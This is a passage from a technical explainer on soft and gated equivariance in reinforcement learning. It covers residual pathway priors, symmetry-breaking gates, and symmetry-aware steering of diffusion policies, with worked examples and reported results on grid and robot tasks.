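Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, replace each layer with the sum of an equivariant layer and an unconstrained one. Training penalizes large weights in both, but much more heavily in the unconstrained layer. The network therefore fits as much of the data as possible with the equivariant layer and uses the unconstrained layer for the rest.

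Suppose a boat must return to the middle of a channel. At x metres to the right of the middle, the correct rudder setting is 2x in still air and 2x + 0.5 in a steady crosswind. Without wind, the task is symmetric under reflection, so reversing the sign of x reverses the sign of the setting. A small relaxed network could compute wx + b, where wx respects the reflection and b breaks it. With enough crosswind data from both sides of the channel, training finds w close to 2 and b close to 0.5, despite the penalty on b.

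Now suppose that all the training data come from x = 1, where the correct setting is 2.5, and that the penalty on b² is 100 times the penalty on w². The exact fit with the lowest penalty has w at about 2.475 and b at about 0.025. At x = −1 the network outputs −2.45, but the correct setting is −1.5. The symmetric part has fitted nearly all of the wind's effect, so the network reverses that effect on the other side. Data from a second point on the right would help this tiny network, because two points on a straight line determine both w and b. But the symmetric part of a real network can fit almost any pattern on one side, so a relaxed network may behave much like a strict one far from its training data.

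Finzi and colleagues tested their networks on data from two simulated physical systems, including a double pendulum, with ten trials per condition. They penalized the free weights 100,000 times as strongly as the equivariant ones. The relaxed network did as well as a strictly equivariant one when the symmetry was exact, and as well as a plain network when the built-in symmetry was absent from the system. It did better than both when the symmetry was approximate, for example because of wind on the pendulum. They also report better results than standard reinforcement learning on simulated walking robots.

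Other designs relax weight sharing directly. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) replaces the single filter of a group convolution with several filters whose mixture can vary. More filters allow larger departures from the symmetry. *Approximate Equivariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Jung Yeon Park and colleagues, applies relaxed networks to reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues adapted that paper's mechanism for continuous control by multiplying each output of an equivariant layer by a learned number that starts at 1. In the four-rotation layer described earlier, if training changes one of the four multipliers to 0.5, rotating the input no longer just shifts the outputs, and the layer can treat one direction differently from the others.

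### A gate for each state and action

A relaxed layer loosens the symmetry throughout the network, even if a wall breaks it in only one place. Chang and colleagues instead train a gate λ(x, a), where x is again the state and goal together. The agent uses the symmetry where the gate is 0 and ignores it where the gate is 1. In theory, if the gate is 1 wherever the symmetry fails, the earlier bound on the value error falls to zero.

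The agent has to find these places from its own experience:

1. Two networks learn to predict the next state from the same stored steps. One is equivariant and the other is a plain network.
2. For each stored step, the program measures how much the two predictions differ. On a grid, it uses the total variation distance between the predicted probabilities. For continuous states, it uses the squared difference.
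3. The program labels a step as symmetry-breaking if this difference exceeds a threshold, which is usually the running mean plus κ standard deviations.
4. The gate, another plain network, learns to predict the labels.
5. The agent has an equivariant critic and a plain one, and the gate selects which of them to use for each state and action.
6. The actor has to choose between its equivariant and plain policies before it knows the action. A second gate, which sees only the state, therefore aims to switch to the plain policy if the first gate flags any action there.

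The two predictors differ at a wall because the equivariant one can only learn an average over rotated copies of a move. In the earlier example, where a wall blocks one of four copies, the equivariant predictor is off by 3/4 in the blocked copy and by 1/4 in each open one.

Suppose there are 100 orbits of four equally common moves, and this is the only wall. With perfect training, the two predictors differ on four of the 400 moves. The mean difference is about 0.004 and the standard deviation about 0.043, so κ = 1.5 gives a threshold of about 0.07. The differences on all four moves exceed it, including those on the three open moves. The agent avoids the mistake at the wall but must learn each of the open moves without help from the symmetry.

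### Results with the gate

Chang and colleagues first used grids of 15 by 15 cells with up to 40 fixed obstacles. The agent received its own position and the goal's, but no direct information about the obstacles, and the assumed symmetry was rotation by quarter turns. Without obstacles, the gate stayed close to 0 and the gated agent did as well as a strictly equivariant one. As the number of obstacles grew, the strict agent's performance fell much faster than the others'. The relaxed agents were only slightly better than a plain one. The gated agent did best, and its lead grew with the number of obstacles.

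The gated agent also did best when half the obstacles became passable cells with a penalty. In this version, the predictors estimated rewards as well as next states. In a third version with 40 obstacles, each agent moved in its chosen direction only 65% of the time. The strict agent did reasonably well in this version because random slips sometimes carried it around an obstacle.

Results with simulated robots were more mixed:

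- In Fetch Reach, where an arm moves its gripper to a point, the gated, strict and approximately equivariant agents performed similarly.
- UR5e Reach is the task mentioned earlier in which the gripper must also reach a given orientation and strict agents became unstable or collapsed. The approximately equivariant agents had the same problem. The gated agent relied more on its plain networks and did best.
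- With the four-legged Ant, the gated agent learned fastest and ended highest.
- With Hopper, a one-legged robot, the gated agent learned fastest, but plain learning ended slightly higher.
- With Swimmer, whose left-right symmetry is nearly exact, the strict and approximately equivariant agents ended highest and the gated agent slightly lower.

The collapse in UR5e Reach may have more than one cause. The networks treated the arm's movement commands as unchanged when the scene rotates, which is correct if the commands are given in the gripper's own frame. If they are given in a fixed frame, they should rotate with the scene, and the strict agent would have had the wrong symmetry everywhere, not just near joint limits.

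The gate's decisions also don't seem to matter much in Fetch Reach. When the researchers replaced the gate with a constant mixture, half equivariant and half plain, the agent did about as well. Having both kinds of network may have been enough. On the Ant, the agent with the constant mixture learned less steadily but eventually performed reasonably well.

The extra networks slow training. Chang and colleagues add that if something such as gravity breaks the symmetry almost everywhere, the agent mostly uses its plain networks and gains little.

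### Steering a policy that is already equivariant

A fixed symmetry can also cause problems when an agent improves an existing policy. If the denoising steps of a diffusion policy add no randomness, the action is a function π(s, z) of the state s and the starting noise z. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves the diffusion policy unchanged and trains a second, smaller policy to choose z.

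*Symmetry-Aware Steering of Equivariant Diffusion Policies* (Park, Chang and colleagues, 2025) combines this with rotation symmetry. If every denoising step is equivariant, rotating both the state s and the noise z by h rotates the action by h, so π(hs, hz) = hπ(s, z). Choosing the noise is itself a decision problem, with z as the action. If the original task is group-invariant, so is the noise-selection problem, because choosing hz in state hs has the rotated effect of choosing z in state s. In theory, the steering policy should therefore be equivariant.

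They compared plain steering, strictly equivariant steering with eight rotations, and a relaxed version based on Finzi and colleagues' method. The diffusion policy was equivariant in all cases. It had learned from 3 demonstrations of lifting a cube, 100 of stacking two cubes, and 200 of fitting a square nut onto a peg. The table shows the highest success rate during training, averaged over five runs.

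| Task in Park and colleagues | Before steering | Plain | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 0.617 | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.820 |
| Stacking | 0.568 | 0.740 | 0.728 | 0.800 |
| Fitting the nut | 0.275 | 0.552 | 0.644 | 0.604 |

In lifting, the peak figures make plain steering look better than it was. In three of its five runs, performance improved early and then collapsed, and the critic's estimates grew out of control. Park and colleagues think an invariant critic avoids this because each recorded step also corrects its estimates for all rotated copies of that step, which leaves fewer unfamiliar actions to overestimate.

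Strict steering did worst in stacking. Park and colleagues attribute this to joint limits and singularities but did not test that explanation separately. The gap between strict and plain steering is too small to mean much. With 50 attempts per evaluation and five runs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.03 from chance alone. The relaxed version's lead of 0.07 over strict steering is somewhat better evidence that strict symmetry hurt performance.

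### Gates outside the training range

The gate experiments measured how well agents learned their training tasks, so they don't show whether a gate makes good decisions for goals outside the training range. Suppose a short wall again blocks the point agent's way in case (a), which lies outside the unit square. The agent has a gate and built-in quarter turns, but it has trained only on open ground inside the square.

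The agent has no data from around the wall. Its equivariant predictor predicts open ground there, as in the square. Its plain predictor extrapolates, and how closely the two agree depends on how well it does so, not on whether there is a wall. The gate is also a plain network trained on labels from the square, so its output near the wall is an extrapolation too.

If the gate leaves the symmetry on, the agent reaches its goals on open ground but walks into the wall. If the gate switches the symmetry off, the plain policy takes over, which was never trained outside the square either. It may fail even on open ground, and it has no information about the wall. With no data from a region, leaving the symmetry on is therefore usually better, unless a mistake would be dangerous. In that case the agent should stop, but neither policy has learned to do so.

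The check used by Pinneri and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its result depends on how the network extrapolates and not on the world. Suppose their model learns the rule s′ = s + a inside the unit square and extrapolates it exactly outside. Every shift then gives an error of zero, so the limits grow indefinitely and the shifted trips pass through any wall outside the square. If the model's predicted positions level off outside the square, the error rises at the edge and the limits stop there, even if there are no walls beyond it.

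Their point-mass test avoided this problem because the recorded trajectories started all over the arena. The model had never been given the test positions as goals, but it had relevant data about them because the trajectories covered those states.

Evidence from image classifiers also suggests that a symmetry learned from data holds less well on new inputs. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how closely the outputs of trained networks follow small transformations of the image. The networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger for images from outside the training distribution. Exactly equivariant layers, by contrast, keep the symmetry for every input.

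A gate can work in new places if its input shows what breaks the symmetry. For example, a robot with a camera could learn from walls in its training area to switch the symmetry off whenever a similar wall is ahead. But the plain policy that takes over must also be able to get around a wall in that position. Rotating the wall along with the rest of the scene, as described earlier, solves both problems if training included a matching trip with a wall.

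The agent can also collect a little data in the new region. If the equivariant predictor predicts a movement of 0.1 and the agent doesn't move, a single step reveals the obstacle. Pinneri and colleagues suggest using such errors to guide exploration, so that an agent tests whether a symmetry holds before relying on it. These tests enlarge the training range, but they may require far less data than learning the whole task in the new region.

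### Built-in symmetry and more data

If a plain network can learn a symmetry from data, special layers may be unnecessary once the data and the network are large enough. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this with transformers on a benchmark of interacting rigid bodies. They varied the network size, the number of training steps and the amount of data.

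The equivariant networks needed less data, but plain networks caught up when they trained on transformed copies of the examples (augmentation) for enough epochs, or passes through the data. When both had the same computation budget, the equivariant networks did better at every budget tested. The two kinds of network also differed in how best to divide the budget between a larger network and longer training. So augmentation can make up for a shortage of data, but the plain network then needs more computation than the equivariant one.

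Augmentation uses the same knowledge as special layers, because the engineer has to choose the transformations. Collecting more data doesn't require that knowledge, but it helps with out-of-range goals only if the new data come from new places, since even a million more trips within the unit square would not include case (a).

Hongbo Wang's 2026 preprint on world models, described earlier, compared these alternatives on a small scale. The plain networks that did badly at unseen orientations were 4.5 to 7.4 times as large as the equivariant ones. Augmenting their training data with copies rotated through the whole group lowered the ratio of their error at unseen orientations to that at familiar ones, to 1.06–1.46. When a planner used the models for control, the ratio was 1.071 with augmentation and 1.000 with built-in symmetry, over three runs.

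A robot whose error grows by 7% in some directions may still complete its task, and reducing its error in every direction could help more than making the error equal across directions. In image classification, *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* compared 410 networks and found that larger networks, more data and better training methods reduced equivariance error more than the architectural fix of blurring before discarding cells. Blurring is only an approximate fix, so this comparison does not apply to exactly equivariant layers.

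Special layers also take more work to implement. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Incorporating Symmetry in Diffusion Policy*, describe this extra work as a substantial barrier to wider use and look for simpler ways to get the same benefits.

Building a symmetry into a model can still reduce error at unseen orientations when the symmetry holds only approximately. Hongbo Wang gradually broke the rotation symmetry of a simulated three-dimensional world while keeping it built into the model. The model's error at unseen orientations rose, but it stayed below that of a plain network without augmentation, even past 50% on the preprint's scale of symmetry breaking.
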